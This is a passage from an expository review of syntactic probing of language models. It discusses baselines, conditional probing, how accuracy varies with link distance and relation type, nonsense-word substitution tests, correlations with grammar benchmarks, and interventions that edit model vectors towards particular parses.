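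Pimentel and colleagues' results show that real probes are far from perfect. They estimated a gain of −0.13 bits for parts of speech in Turkish, but the true gain cannot be negative, because a contextual vector determines the word and hence its static vector. With limited data, their probe found the part of speech more easily from fastText.

In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) reply that probing should instead measure the information that a chosen family of probes, such as linear ones, can use. An encrypted document contains the same information about its topic as the original, but a reader without the key can use only the original. Similarly, a model can make syntax easier to extract, which increases the information that a limited family of probes can use.

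Pimentel and Cotterell, two of the researchers behind the original argument, revised it in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021), which measures what a probe can extract after seeing a limited number of examples. They trained probes on training sets of 50 sizes, from a single example to a whole treebank. With very few labelled English links, vectors from BERT and its relatives made predictions worse than using the frequency of each relation, because the probes overfitted. FastText vectors helped even then. The lead of contextual vectors can therefore be negative or positive, depending on how many annotated examples the probe gets.

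*An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes* (2020) connects this approach to control tasks. It finds that random controls on the labels and on the vectors are equivalent for choosing a probe that estimates information well. This result concerns only the choice of probe, not what training added to the vectors.

*Bird's Eye* (Hou and Sachan, 2021) applies information measures to whole parse trees instead of labels. It turns each tree into a set of vectors, one per word, and estimates how much information BERT's vectors share with them. It then scales the estimate so that random vectors score 0 and the tree vectors themselves score 1. BERT scored well above two kinds of static vectors on syntax. But because the scale starts from random vectors, BERT's score includes whatever information word identity provides, so readers still have to compare it with the static vectors' scores.

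The method trains a small network to estimate the information, and the estimate can come from the same sentences the network was trained on. Memorisation could therefore inflate the estimate, but it probably contributes little, because the estimate for random vectors stayed below a thousandth of the maximum.

### Giving the probe the baseline as well

Subtraction compares one probe that sees only the baseline's vectors with another that sees only the model's. If the model has discarded something that the baseline contains, this counts against the model even if it has added something new. Conditional probing avoids the problem by giving the second probe both sets of vectors. If B is the baseline's vector and h the model's, Hewitt and colleagues calculate

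score([B; h]) − score([B; 0])

where the brackets mean that one vector follows the other in a single longer vector. The zeros keep the input the same length when h is absent.

Suppose there are 100 links to label. In 90 of them, the two words alone determine the relation. In the other ten, like love–blind, two relations are equally likely without context. The static vectors give the right label for all 90 and for half of the other ten, so they score 95. Now suppose the model's vectors encode the relation only for the ten ambiguous links. The probe labels those ten correctly. For the other 90, it always guesses the most common relation and is right 18 times, for a total of 28.

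- Subtraction gives 28 − 95 = −67, as if the model were much worse than useless.
- Conditional probing gives 100 − 95 = 5, which is the number of links that the model's vectors add.

If both probes trained perfectly, the conditional result could never be lower than the simple difference, because the second probe could ignore B. Subtraction can therefore understate what the vectors add to a baseline but should not overstate it. The difference is still not a lower bound on learned syntax, because the vectors may be adding knowledge about meaning.

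Real models discard much less information than the invented model. Hewitt and colleagues tested ELMo with its input vectors as the baseline, using linear probes applied to one word at a time. The table gives the results in bits.

| Property | Layer | Subtraction | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation | First | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Dependency relation | Second | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Part of speech | First | 0.20 | 0.22 |
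| Part of speech | Second | 0.16 | 0.20 |

For ELMo's first layer, subtraction gave almost the same result as conditioning. Conditioning raised the second layer's result more, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suggestion that word identity is harder to extract there. This cut the first layer's advantage on parts of speech from 0.04 bits to 0.02. In RoBERTa, subtraction made part-of-speech information appear to fade in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that only the part already available from the input vectors was fading. These differences are small enough for noise to matter. On a sentiment task, the conditional result for ELMo's first layer was 0.01 bits below the subtraction result, which could not happen with perfect training.

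Researchers can also add the baseline to a probe that already has the model's vectors, to find out what information the vectors lack. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) added the probability that the model assigns to a sentence to probes that predict whether the sentence is grammatical. This brought no consistent improvement. A separate probe could recover much of that probability from the vectors, so they probably already contained most of its useful information.

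Conditional probing still needs a ceiling. In Garg's experiments with a small transformer trained on a statistical task, the conditional gain fell from 0.58 to 0.31 when the input data became noisier. But the maximum possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33, so the model still achieved about 95 percent of it. Differences in gain between two treebanks or languages might likewise reflect how much context can contribute in each.

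Hewitt and colleagues predicted labels instead of trees, but their design could also work with the structural probe. The predicted distance between words i and j would be

‖U(B_i − B_j) + V(h_i − h_j)‖²

where U and V are the parts of the probe's matrix that act on the baseline's and the model's vectors. If B contained a static vector and a position vector for each word, as in Fast+Pos, the increase in UUAS over a probe trained on B alone would show how much the model's vectors add to word identity and position. For GPT-J or Llama, whose input vectors contain no positions, this would be a fairer comparison than subtracting the score of layer 0.

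## Which links trained models recover that baselines miss

The chain recovers every link between neighbouring words and none of the longer ones. A trained model's lead over it is therefore the number of longer links the model recovers minus the number of neighbouring links it misses. On PTB, 489 of every 1,000 links join neighbours and 511 are longer. BERT-base recovers 798 of every 1,000, so even if it recovers all 489 neighbouring links, it must also recover 309 of the longer ones, or 60 percent. If it misses a tenth of the neighbouring links, it must recover 70 percent of the longer ones.

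This minimum of 60 percent equals BERT-base's error reduction over the chain, because the chain misses exactly the longer links. For the recent models that Chen and Chin probed on English web text, a chain score of about 42 would put the minimum between 24 and 43 percent. The trees that Hoover and colleagues built from language models' word probabilities, without a trained probe, contained only 13 to 25 percent of the longer links.

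Most of the longer links are fairly short. A system that recovered every PTB link up to distance 3 and nothing else would score about 82, slightly more than BERT-base. A probe on static vectors and positions could find many of the links at distances 2 and 3, such as the one between "the" and "dog" in "the big dog". So you can't tell from the overall score whether a model recovers links like the one between "dog" and "barks", four positions apart.

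### Accuracy by distance

Diego-Simón and colleagues trained probes on layer 16 of Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large, using about 11,800 sentences of English web text. On other sentences from the same treebank, the probes were less accurate when the linked words were further apart and when the link was deeper in the tree. Accuracy depended little on how well the language model could predict the words.

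Distance and depth tend to increase together in natural text. To separate them, the researchers generated 80,000 sentences from a small grammar and checked whether the recovered trees linked each subject to its verb.

| Type of sentence | Example | Distance from subject to verb |
|---|---|---|
| Adverbs before the verb | The mouse quickly and silently moves | 4 |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves | 7 |
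| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves | 9, 5 and 1 |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves | 1, 1 and 1 |

In the sentences with adverbs, a distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. These sentences have only one noun, so confusion between the subject and another noun can't explain the drop.

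In the centre-embedded sentences, the probes did best on the innermost pair ("fox protects" in the example), even though it is the deepest in the tree. Its two words are neighbours, while "mouse" and "moves" are nine positions apart, so distance mattered more than depth. Depth also had an effect, most clearly in the right-branching sentences. Every subject there is next to its verb, so the chain recovers all the subject–verb links. The probes on the trained models recovered fewer, and they missed more in deeper clauses, with some improvement in the last one.

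Prepositional phrases caused the most striking errors. In sentences like "the dog near the trees barks", the probes often linked "trees" to "barks", as the chain does. Even with a single prepositional phrase, wrong analyses outnumbered correct ones. The probes often linked the verb to both nouns, which rules out the correct link between "dog" and "trees" because a tree cannot contain a loop. They also tended to miss the link between the preposition and its noun. BERT-large had less trouble with these sentences than the left-to-right models, perhaps because its vector for "dog" can reflect the verb that follows it.

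The errors were more common when both nouns had the same number, as in "the dogs near the trees bark", than when only the subject matched the verb. They were also more common when the verb had the wrong form for its subject. The probe was therefore using grammatical number, which the chain ignores, as well as position. Using number need not require context, however. "Dog" and "barks" are singular in any sentence, so a probe on static vectors could also learn to place them closer together than "trees" and "barks". Diego-Simón and colleagues did not test static vectors.

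They compared the probes with the models' raw activations by measuring distances between the vectors without multiplying by B, the matrix the probe learns from the treebank. The trained probes were generally much more accurate, but the raw activations matched them on links ten levels deep and on the innermost pair in centre-embedded sentences. The probes also easily beat the noisy version of linear distance, but that baseline is a weak test for longer links because it rarely produces any unless the noise is large.

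The probe probably causes some of the decline with distance. Diego-Simón and colleagues also tested a polar probe, which extends the structural probe to predict the direction and type of each link, and its accuracy on the same vectors fell more slowly with distance. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (2022) likewise found that a full parser made smaller errors on long links than a linear probe did, across treebanks in which the median link spans two positions. Diego-Simón and colleagues also suggest that the models may store syntax in a form that no linear map can recover accurately, or may not fully represent it.

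### Accuracy by relation

Link length varies greatly between grammatical relations, so distance also affects which relations a probe recovers. Vigneaux and colleagues calculated the share of links that structural probes recovered for each of 42 relations in PTB. The table shows examples from the top, middle and bottom of the range for BERT-base. It also lists each relation's number of links in the development set and the distance within which 90 percent of its links fall.

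| Relation | Example of linked words | Links | 90% within | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed expression | "as well" in "as well as" | 51 | 1 | Highest |
| Passive auxiliary | "was eaten" | 286 | 2 | Highest |
| Expletive | "there is" | 32 | 4 | Highest |
| Adjective | "big dog" | 2,506 | 2 | Upper middle |
| Relative clause | "dog" and "barks" in "the dog that barks" | 290 | 9 | Lower middle |
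| Coordination | "dogs" and "cats" in "dogs and cats" | 1,009 | 13 | Lower middle |
| Parataxis | "learned" and "forget" in "I learned my lesson: don't forget" | 56 | 17 | Lowest |
| Adverbial clause | "burned" and "forgot" in "it burned because I forgot" | 293 | 17 | Lowest |

Frequency does not explain the order. Adverbial clauses and passive auxiliaries are about equally common but are at opposite ends of it. Parataxis, which places two clauses side by side without a conjunction, is more common than the expletive relation but much harder to recover.

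A trained model can be highly accurate on a relation and still have only a small lead over the chain. At least nine in ten links in fixed expressions join neighbours, so even a perfect model could beat the chain by no more than ten points there. More of the overall lead probably comes from common relations with links of moderate length. Articles, subjects, prepositions and the objects of prepositions account for 40 percent of the development set's links, and 90 percent of the links in each of these relations fall within three to seven positions.

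To find out what makes a relation hard to recover, Vigneaux and colleagues fitted a regression to the 42 accuracies, giving more weight to relations with more links. For BERT-base, the prediction is

accuracy = 1.045 − 0.252 m + 0.163 s − 0.082 H

where m is the average of the logarithm of linear distance, s is its standard deviation and H measures the diversity of the heads. These three properties explain 74 percent of the weighted variance between relations.

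On a logarithmic scale, a move from one position to two counts as much as a move from eight to sixteen. Doubling the length of every link in a relation would raise m by ln 2, or 0.69, and lower predicted accuracy by 17 percentage points. The coefficient for s is positive, so relations with more varied distances do better than relations with the same average but less variation. Vigneaux and colleagues attribute this to the extra short links that such relations tend to have.

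H is a version of entropy that takes the similarity between words into account:

H = −Σ_x p(x) log₂ Σ_y Z_xy p(y)

Here p(x) is the share of the relation's links that have x as their head, and Z_xy is the similarity between the fastText vectors of x and y, with negative values set to zero. If a relation has two equally common heads whose vectors have a similarity of 0, H is 1 bit, the same as ordinary entropy. If the similarity is 0.8, the inner sum is 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 for each word, and H is 0.15 bits. A relation whose heads are all verbs of speaking thus has a lower H than one with equally many unrelated heads. Each additional bit of H lowers predicted accuracy by about eight points.

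The same pattern held in all five models, though the effect of s fell short of statistical significance in ModernBERT.

| Model | R² | Average log distance (m) | Spread (s) | Diversity of heads (H) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 0.74 | −0.252 | +0.163 | −0.082 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | 0.61 | −0.226 | +0.186 | −0.067 |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.70 | −0.216 | +0.103 | −0.056 |
| GPT-2 | 0.74 | −0.218 | +0.143 | −0.076 |
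| GPT-J-6B | 0.75 | −0.193 | +0.125 | −0.069 |

Vigneaux and colleagues interpret the effect of diverse heads as a limit on abstraction, meaning that the models seem to represent a relation less well when it covers a wide range of words. They suggest that attention connects a word to its head less easily when the possible heads lie in many directions. The diversity of the dependents had no comparable effect. *Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* also reports that relations with many possible words are harder for a linear probe to capture.

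At least part of this pattern could have a less interesting explanation. A probe on static vectors can more easily learn a relation whose heads resemble one another, and a probe that also has word positions can more easily find nearby heads. Vigneaux and colleagues did not run their regression on either kind of probe. Their only control was the shuffled-word RoBERTa, where R² fell to 0.20 and the effect of distance vanished. Since that model's probes scored no better than chance, the comparison is weak evidence of what a working probe on simpler vectors would find.

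The way accuracy declines with distance is stronger evidence against a purely local explanation. In all five models, average accuracy fell steeply over the first few positions and then almost levelled off. For complement clauses, such as "he needs cookies" in "I think he needs cookies", accuracy hardly depended on distance, although some of these links are among the longest in the treebank. BERT's later layers also recovered long links better than its earlier ones. The chain cannot recover any of these long links, and a rule that favours the nearest suitable word should become less reliable as more words separate the linked pair.

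### Distances that differ when the tree does not

The probe's predicted distances can also differ between links that look identical in the parse tree. Chen and Chin compared questions such as these:

- What did she see him eat?
- What did she expect him to eat?
- What did she think he ate?

In each question, the pronoun before the last verb is linked directly to that verb, so their tree distance is 1. The test used 1,000 sets of three questions, and the probes were trained only on ordinary web text. In most layers of all 13 models, the predicted distance was larger for "him to eat" than for "him eat", and smaller for "he ate" than for "him eat". The differences were roughly 0.1 to 0.5, while the predicted distances were typically 2 to 3.

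Linear distance could explain why the pronoun and verb come out farther apart in "him to eat", where "to" separates them, but not why they come out closer in "he ate" than in "him eat", since they are adjacent in both. Chen and Chin propose that the models represent phases, units that some linguists believe the mind completes one at a time while building a sentence. A clause with a tensed verb, such as "he ate", is a phase, so its words should be more closely connected.

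But the words also differ. "He" is normally a subject and "him" an object, so even static vectors might place "he" closer to a verb. Chen and Chin tried to rule out such explanations by replacing a model's internal vector for the main verb ("see", "expect" or "think") with the one from another version of the question, while keeping the question's words the same. In 8 of the 13 models, this moved the pronoun–verb distance and the distance from "what" to the pronoun in opposite directions, as their theory predicts. In those eight models, at least, the distances depend on the kind of clause the main verb introduces, which static vectors for the pronoun and its verb cannot reflect.

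### Nonsense words

A trained model may also recover a long link because the meanings of the two words fit together. Dogs bark and trees do not, so a model could connect "dog" with "barks" without working out the sentence's structure. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell tested how much probes rely on such clues by replacing words with invented ones, as in Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". For example, "the dog near the trees barks" might become "the plone near the trusks glorbs", which has no clear meaning, but an English speaker can still easily identify the subject.

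They added regular endings such as plural -s to a database of English-like nonwords by rule, which produced 2,377 forms. In the test portion of an English web treebank, they then replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with nonwords of the same detailed part of speech. They left the parse trees unchanged, along with articles, prepositions and other function words. The probes had trained only on normal sentences. If the probes relied on syntax alone, their scores should not have changed.

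All the scores fell. With the perceptron probe, the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa lost an average of 15.4 UUAS points. All three still beat every baseline, and BERT led Fast+Pos, which combines fastText vectors with positions, by 20.4 points. That lead is hard to explain by word meaning, parts of speech or word order alone, because the invented words carry little meaning and Fast+Pos also includes information about parts of speech and word order.

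The structural probe, scored by DSpr., gave a less favourable result. BERT's lead over the majority tree fell from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 fell just below the chain. The chain and the majority tree ignore the words, so their scores could not change, and BERT's lead shrank only because its own score fell by 0.041. This was 53 percent of its lead, which was already small because the majority tree is a strong baseline.

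Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning and that their scores should not serve as evidence about syntax. They do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because the probes may be at fault. A probe trained on ordinary text can improve its predictions by using the fact that dogs bark. When that clue is missing, the probe may fail to use a syntactic clue that is still in the vectors. Training the probes on nonsense sentences as well would make the test fairer, but the researchers did not have enough invented words to do this.

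The treatment of invented words may have put GPT-2 at a particular disadvantage. When a model split a word into pieces, Hall Maudslay and Cotterell used only the first piece's vector. If a model splits "trusks" into "tr" and "usks", BERT's vector for "tr" can include information from "usks", but GPT-2 computes its vector for "tr" before it processes the plural ending. FastText builds its vectors from strings of letters within the word, so the Fast+Pos baseline could still use the ending.

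Neuron-level evidence also suggests that models can process the structure of nonsense sentences. *Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) identified neurons that affect a model's judgments of whether a sentence is grammatical. The neurons that mattered for natural English overlapped substantially with those that mattered for nonsense-word sentences. This is evidence of some shared processing, but it does not show that the model builds the same parse trees for both.

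### Real words in nonsense sentences

Arps and colleagues avoided the problems of invented words by replacing content words with other real words. Each replacement has appeared elsewhere in the treebank with the same part of speech, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. "The dog near the trees barks" might become "the lawyer near the spoons evaporates". Rules for each language then correct details such as "a" and "an". Native speakers judged 78 percent of the English sentences grammatical, compared with 36 percent for an earlier method that did not use dependencies.

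Multilingual BERT lost 3.2 to 7.3 UAS points on the altered sentences, depending on the language. The table compares the trained model's lead over its own input vectors on the original and altered sentences, using Arps and colleagues' scores.

| Language | Trained, original | Input vectors, original | Lead | Trained, altered | Input vectors, altered | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 63.1 | 43.3 | 19.8 | 55.8 | 37.5 | 18.3 |
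| English | 74.2 | 45.6 | 28.6 | 70.4 | 42.1 | 28.3 |
| French | 76.0 | 48.2 | 27.8 | 71.6 | 45.2 | 26.4 |
| German | 84.4 | 49.7 | 34.7 | 81.0 | 44.2 | 36.8 |
| Russian | 75.4 | 46.6 | 28.8 | 72.2 | 43.3 | 28.9 |

Multilingual BERT's lead over its input vectors averages 27.9 points on the original sentences and 27.7 on the altered ones. The new words lower both scores by about the same amount, so the information they remove was mostly available without context. In these five languages, very little of the lead seems to depend on words whose meanings fit together.

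The test is milder than the one with invented words. In English, it replaced only 38 percent of all words and 59 percent of verbs, because many verbs had no substitute with a matching set of dependents, so some pairs of related words remained. The new words were also familiar to the model, and the probe averaged the vectors of all a word's pieces. These differences probably help explain why the scores fell much less than in Hall Maudslay and Cotterell's experiment, although the probes and metrics differed too.

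GPT-2 and RoBERTa both lost 3.6 UAS points in English here, falling to 49.5 and 67.3 respectively. This is consistent with word-piece handling having contributed to GPT-2's poor result on invented words. But another left-to-right model, the multilingual mGPT, lost more than multilingual BERT in every language, including 12.6 points in Arabic.

Arps and colleagues also tried choosing replacements by part of speech alone, which can produce sentences like "the dog near the trees devours", where the verb lacks an object. Multilingual BERT's score in English then fell to 66.0, which is 8.2 points below its score on the original sentences, instead of 3.8. So more than half of the loss came from words that did not fit the sentence's structure, and a researcher who used only this method could easily mistake that part for an effect of meaning.

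## Whether the recovered trees bear on what models do

A probe's lead over every baseline shows that training made tree structure easier to extract from a model's vectors, but not that the model uses that structure. Researchers add the probe after the model is trained, and the network's later layers may not use the directions in the vector space that the probe relies on. In "the dog near the trees ___", a probe might correctly link "dog" to the verb while the model gives "barks" a higher probability than "bark" for another reason, such as a rule that the verb matches the first noun.

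If models rely on these trees, models with more accurate trees should do better on tests of grammar. Altering a model's vectors so that the probe recovers a different tree should also change the model's predictions to match the new tree.

### Probe scores and grammar tests in 32 models

Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, compared probe scores with grammar scores across 32 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. Of these, 21 are left-to-right models such as GPT-2, Llama 3 and Mistral, seven are relatives of BERT, and four are versions of T5, which combines the two designs. They trained three syntax probes on PTB sentences, using UD trees from an automatic parser:

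- the structural probe, with a matrix of 256 rows
- an orthogonal version, which rotates the vectors and then stretches or shrinks each coordinate
- a head-word probe, which uses distances between transformed vectors to pick each word's head

Before probing, they subtracted each word's input vector from its later vectors to reduce the influence of word meaning.

The grammar tests came from BLiMP, a benchmark with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs covering 13 grammatical phenomena. In one pair, "The prints of every vase aggravate Nina" is acceptable and the same sentence with "aggravates" is not. A model passes if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. Agarwal and colleagues then fitted a line through the 32 models:

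BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ · probe score

A slope β₁ of 0.133 means that a model with a UUAS 10 points higher tends to score 1.3 points higher on BLiMP. The p-value is the probability of a slope at least this far from zero if the two scores were unrelated. For individual phenomena, the table gives p-values corrected for the number of tests.

| Probe | Slope, all of BLiMP | p | Slope, anaphor agreement | p | Slope, subject–verb agreement | p |
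|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.165 | 0.019 | −0.108 | 1.0 |
| Orthogonal | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.173 | 0.002 | −0.119 | 1.0 |
| Head-word | 0.000 | 0.998 | 0.102 | 1.0 | −0.205 | 1.0 |

No probe significantly predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole. Of the 13 phenomena, only anaphor agreement (matching words like "himself" to their nouns) had a significant slope, and only with two of the probes. For subject–verb agreement, where finding the right subject should matter most, all three slopes were slightly negative.

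Agarwal and colleagues also examined four difficult sets of pairs, two on subject–verb agreement and two on questions. For each pair, they checked whether the structural probe recovered the link that seemed most relevant, such as the one between "prints" and "aggravate". For most models, the probe and the model were both right or both wrong in only 40 to 60 percent of cases in three of the four sets. This is close to the rate expected if the two results were unrelated. For example, if the probe finds the link in 60 percent of sentences and the model passes 60 percent of pairs, their results would match by chance in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 percent of cases.

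Comparisons within each model gave a similar result. Only 8 of the 67 sets had five or more models whose average UUAS was significantly higher on the pairs they passed than on the pairs they failed.

### The control probe

A correlation between probe scores and grammar scores would not have been conclusive either, because some models may have better vectors, which could raise both scores. Agarwal and colleagues therefore trained a control probe on a task unrelated to sentence structure. It takes two words with the same detailed part of speech, such as "dog" and "tree", and recovers the distance between their GloVe vectors, which are static like fastText's. Because the words in each pair share a part of speech, the probe cannot succeed by telling nouns from verbs.

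A check of the design used 500 words in ten contexts each. After the control probe's transformation, a word's vectors hardly varied between sentences, so the probe had discarded nearly all the context.

The control probe still predicted one of the grammar scores, the one for irregular forms such as "broke" versus "broken". Its slope was 0.287 (p = 0.009), and it explained 30 percent of the variance between models after adjustment. By comparison, the structural probe explained 27 percent for anaphor agreement. A version of the control trained on the head-word probe's layers also predicted accuracy on BLiMP as a whole (p = 0.031), though it explained only 12 percent of the variance. No syntax probe predicted overall BLiMP accuracy.

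Agarwal and colleagues conclude that an isolated correlation between a probe and a grammar test is weak evidence that the model uses syntactic representations. But the control does not explain away the anaphor result, because the structural probe's slope barely changed (0.168, p = 0.040) when they put both probes in the same regression.

Agarwal and colleagues' finding that probes have no convincing predictive power also does not rule out a relationship. The structural probe's overall result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28, and with 32 models the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.6. Subtracting the chain baseline would leave the slope unchanged, because its score is the same for every model. Untrained copies of the models would each have their own score, so a model's lead over its untrained copy might predict grammar better than its raw score does, but Agarwal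 and colleagues did not test this.

### Changing the parse inside BERT

Interventions test use more directly. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, used sentences with two possible parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". If "the boy and the dog" is one phrase, the missing word should be "were". If "the dog" begins a new clause, it should be "was". Their method works as follows:

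1. Train a distance probe on the vectors from one layer of BERT-large.
2. Choose one of the two parses.
3. Adjust the sentence's vectors by gradient descent until the probe's predicted distances fit that parse. The probe and BERT stay unchanged.
4. Pass the adjusted vectors through BERT's remaining layers and read off the probabilities of the missing word.

When the researchers used a three-layer distance probe to edit any layer from 4 to 21, plural verbs were more likely under the plural parse than under the singular parse. In "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran", the parse with "the vet" as the subject of "ran" made adverbs such as "suddenly" more likely, and the other parse made nouns and pronouns such as "she" more likely. Linear distance probes had weaker effects, and depth probes had no consistent effect.

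The study has no control with random directions or an untrained network. Comparing two valid parses partly makes up for this, since general damage to the vectors would not favour "were" under one parse and "was" under the other. The edits might still have worked through something other than the tree. Diego-Simón and colleagues found that structural probes are sensitive to grammatical number, so an edit could have changed number directly, though that would not explain the choice between adverbs and nouns.

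The same method had no consistent effect on a BERT model further trained to answer questions, although the probes recovered trees from its vectors well. The model might have contained the trees without using them. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) proposed another explanation. If a vector stores the same syntactic information twice, the probe may learn to use one copy while the model uses the other, so editing the probe's copy would not change the output.

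They found signs of such redundancy in BERT-base. The first half of each vector contained an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree, the second half 2.6 and the whole vector 2.7. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) To address this, they used a dropout probe, which hides a random selection of the vector's entries at each training step and so has to learn from all the copies.

In one test, the question-answering model read "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" Editing layer 2 to switch between parses changed the probability of the answer by at most 2 percent with an ordinary probe and by roughly 20 percent with a dropout probe. Effects were smaller for two other kinds of ambiguity. In two models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the edits never changed the output by more than 1 percent. One of these models already scored 99 percent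 on a set of syntactically difficult examples, so it must have solved them in a way that the edits did not affect.

Dropout made the probes less accurate at recovering trees but made the probes' edits more effective, so the probe that recovered trees most accurately was not the best guide to what the model used.

Tucker and colleagues also gave the question-answering model correct parses for sentences like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which were green", and its answers improved. This shows that later layers can respond to syntactic information, but not that they normally receive it in this form. The 2022 study again compared parses with each other and did not include random directions or an untrained model.

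### Editing an unfinished parse in GPT-2

A left-to-right model must predict the next word before the sentence is complete. So in *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models*, Eisape, Gangireddy and colleagues (2022) trained probes to recover unfinished parses from GPT-2. In the unfinished sentence "Even though the band left the party", "the party" may be the object of "left" or the subject of a new clause, as in "the party went on". The probes predict the steps of a parser that keeps partly built trees in a stack and either links the top two or waits for another word.

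Editing layer 2 of the small GPT-2 towards the second parse made continuations like "went on" about eight times as likely on average. The paper equates this with 3 nats, but a factor of eight is 3 bits, and 3 nats would be a factor of about 20. Eisape and colleagues call their effects small in absolute terms.

Only one of their three probes, a small neural network that reads the vectors of the top two words on the stack, had the expected effect. A probe built on Hewitt and Manning's distances and depths did not, which counts against the view that GPT-2 uses syntax in the form of those distances. Even the successful edits did not produce the expected pattern on continuations that fit both parses or neither. These experiments did not include a random-direction or untrained control either.

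### Interventions from 2025 and 2026

Later work often starts from the model's output instead of a treebank. In *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) studied sentences in which a word appears away from its usual position. "I know who the man liked" is complete because "who" is the object of "liked", while "I know that the man liked" still needs an object such as "him".

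They looked for a single direction a in the vectors of Pythia models with 1.4 to 6.9 billion parameters. If b is a vector from one sentence and s the corresponding vector from the other, the intervention replaces b with

b + (s·a − b·a) a

This gives b the same value as s along direction a and leaves b's components perpendicular to a unchanged. They trained the direction a so that the model would predict the continuation that suits the other sentence.

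A direction learned from some constructions also worked on others, such as "It was the boy that the man liked". It transferred much less to two control tasks, subject–verb agreement and the choice of continuation after transitive and intransitive verbs. This suggests that the models use a shared mechanism to process several constructions. But transfer was stronger when both sentences involved people or both involved things, and it did not seem to extend across clause boundaries, so the mechanism is not purely structural.

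A direction trained to change the output may rely on peculiarities of the training sentences. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) warns of such overfitting, and *Causal Drawbridges* (2026) trains a matching control with reversed labels for every intervention.

Chen and Chin swapped the internal vectors of verbs such as "think" and "expect", and used a different control, swapping two verbs that introduce the same kind of clause. Swapping verbs that introduce different kinds of clause consistently changed the probe's distances, but the control swaps did not. They measured only how one internal representation affects another, and left open whether the model's predictions depend on it.

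In *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?*, Timkey and Linzen (2026) directly tested the predictions of the small GPT-2, which has four attention heads that regularly attend from a verb to its subject. In sentences like "The flower by the bed is", they forced all four heads to attend only to "bed", then measured whether the model preferred "blooming", which suits a flower, or "made", which suits a bed. On their scale, 1 means the model behaves as if "flower" were the only noun, and 0 as if "bed" were.

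The average fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. Random sets of four other heads had a larger effect in 12 percent of simulations, which is too often to conclude that the subject heads are special. On a second measure, which uses the probabilities of all possible next words, random heads had a larger effect in only 3.5 percent of simulations. Timkey and Linzen suggest that the subject may also be represented elsewhere in the network, as the results from dropout probes implied for BERT.

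The closest match to a structural probe with a random-direction control is a study outside syntax, *H-Probes* (Dawes, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). They trained distance and depth probes on models that were finding paths through small binary trees, then removed the probes' directions from the vectors. When they applied the method to mathematical word problems, a 14-billion-parameter chat model lost 33.8 points of accuracy with the probes' directions removed and 6.2 with random directions removed. A reasoning model of the same size lost 5.5 points with the probes' directions removed and 2.7 with random ones removed.

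*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (2026) tests its probes with both an untrained baseline and interventions. They pass both tests, but they recover relations of meaning, such as the layout of objects in space, rather than parse trees. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) finds that probes in general pick up directions with little causal effect. Restricting them to more influential directions lowered their median accuracy from 93.8 to 90.4 percent but made them substantially better at steering the model.

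### Learned syntax, or a tree that the probe assembles

The case for learned syntax rests on several results that no baseline reproduces together. Chi and colleagues' probes beat the random network even in languages whose trees were not in the probes' training data. Most of the lead also remains when other words replace the content words. A probe that had only memorised English word pairs could not produce either result. Editing BERT's embeddings towards a parse shifts its predictions in the direction that parse requires, and scrambling the training text harms a model's verb agreement far more than its probe scores. On this view, the model represents grammatical relations because they help it predict words, and if it stores them redundantly, interventions should have only weak effects.

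The opposing case is that the model learns many smaller facts about words in context, and the probe combines them. The vector for "dog" might record a singular noun near the start of a clause, and the vector for "barks" a singular verb that still needs a subject. Both facts help with prediction. A probe trained on tens of thousands of parsed sentences can learn to place such vectors close together, even though no part of the model links them. Many languages share these facts, so the probe would transfer between them too. This account also fits the findings that accuracy falls with distance, that "dog" and "trees" are confused when both have the same number, and that probe scores don't predict grammar scores.

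The difference between the two accounts depends on how much syntactic information the smaller facts contain. If the vector for "barks" identifies "dog" as its subject regardless of the nouns between them, the model has represented a syntactic relation, even if only the probe assembles the full tree. The by-product account therefore requires cruder facts, such as a preference for the first noun that matches the verb in number. GPT-2's strong preference for "blooming" after "The flower by the bed is" is consistent with both accounts, because "flower" is both the subject and the first noun.

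It does suggest that a model's predictions can be better than its recovered trees. In Diego-Simón and colleagues' tests, probes on much larger models mostly misanalysed sentences with this structure. The models and sentences differ, but a model could learn which noun is the subject and store that information in a form that the structural probe detects poorly.

An experiment could separate these possibilities by editing the vectors so that the structural probe links the verb to "trees" instead of "dog", then checking whether the model switches from "barks" to "bark". The order of the nouns would need to vary across the test sentences, so that a first-noun rule sometimes gives the wrong answer. Edits of the same size in random directions would control for general damage. Edits along the directions of a probe trained only on word identity and position would show whether the effect requires more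 than the information in the baselines.
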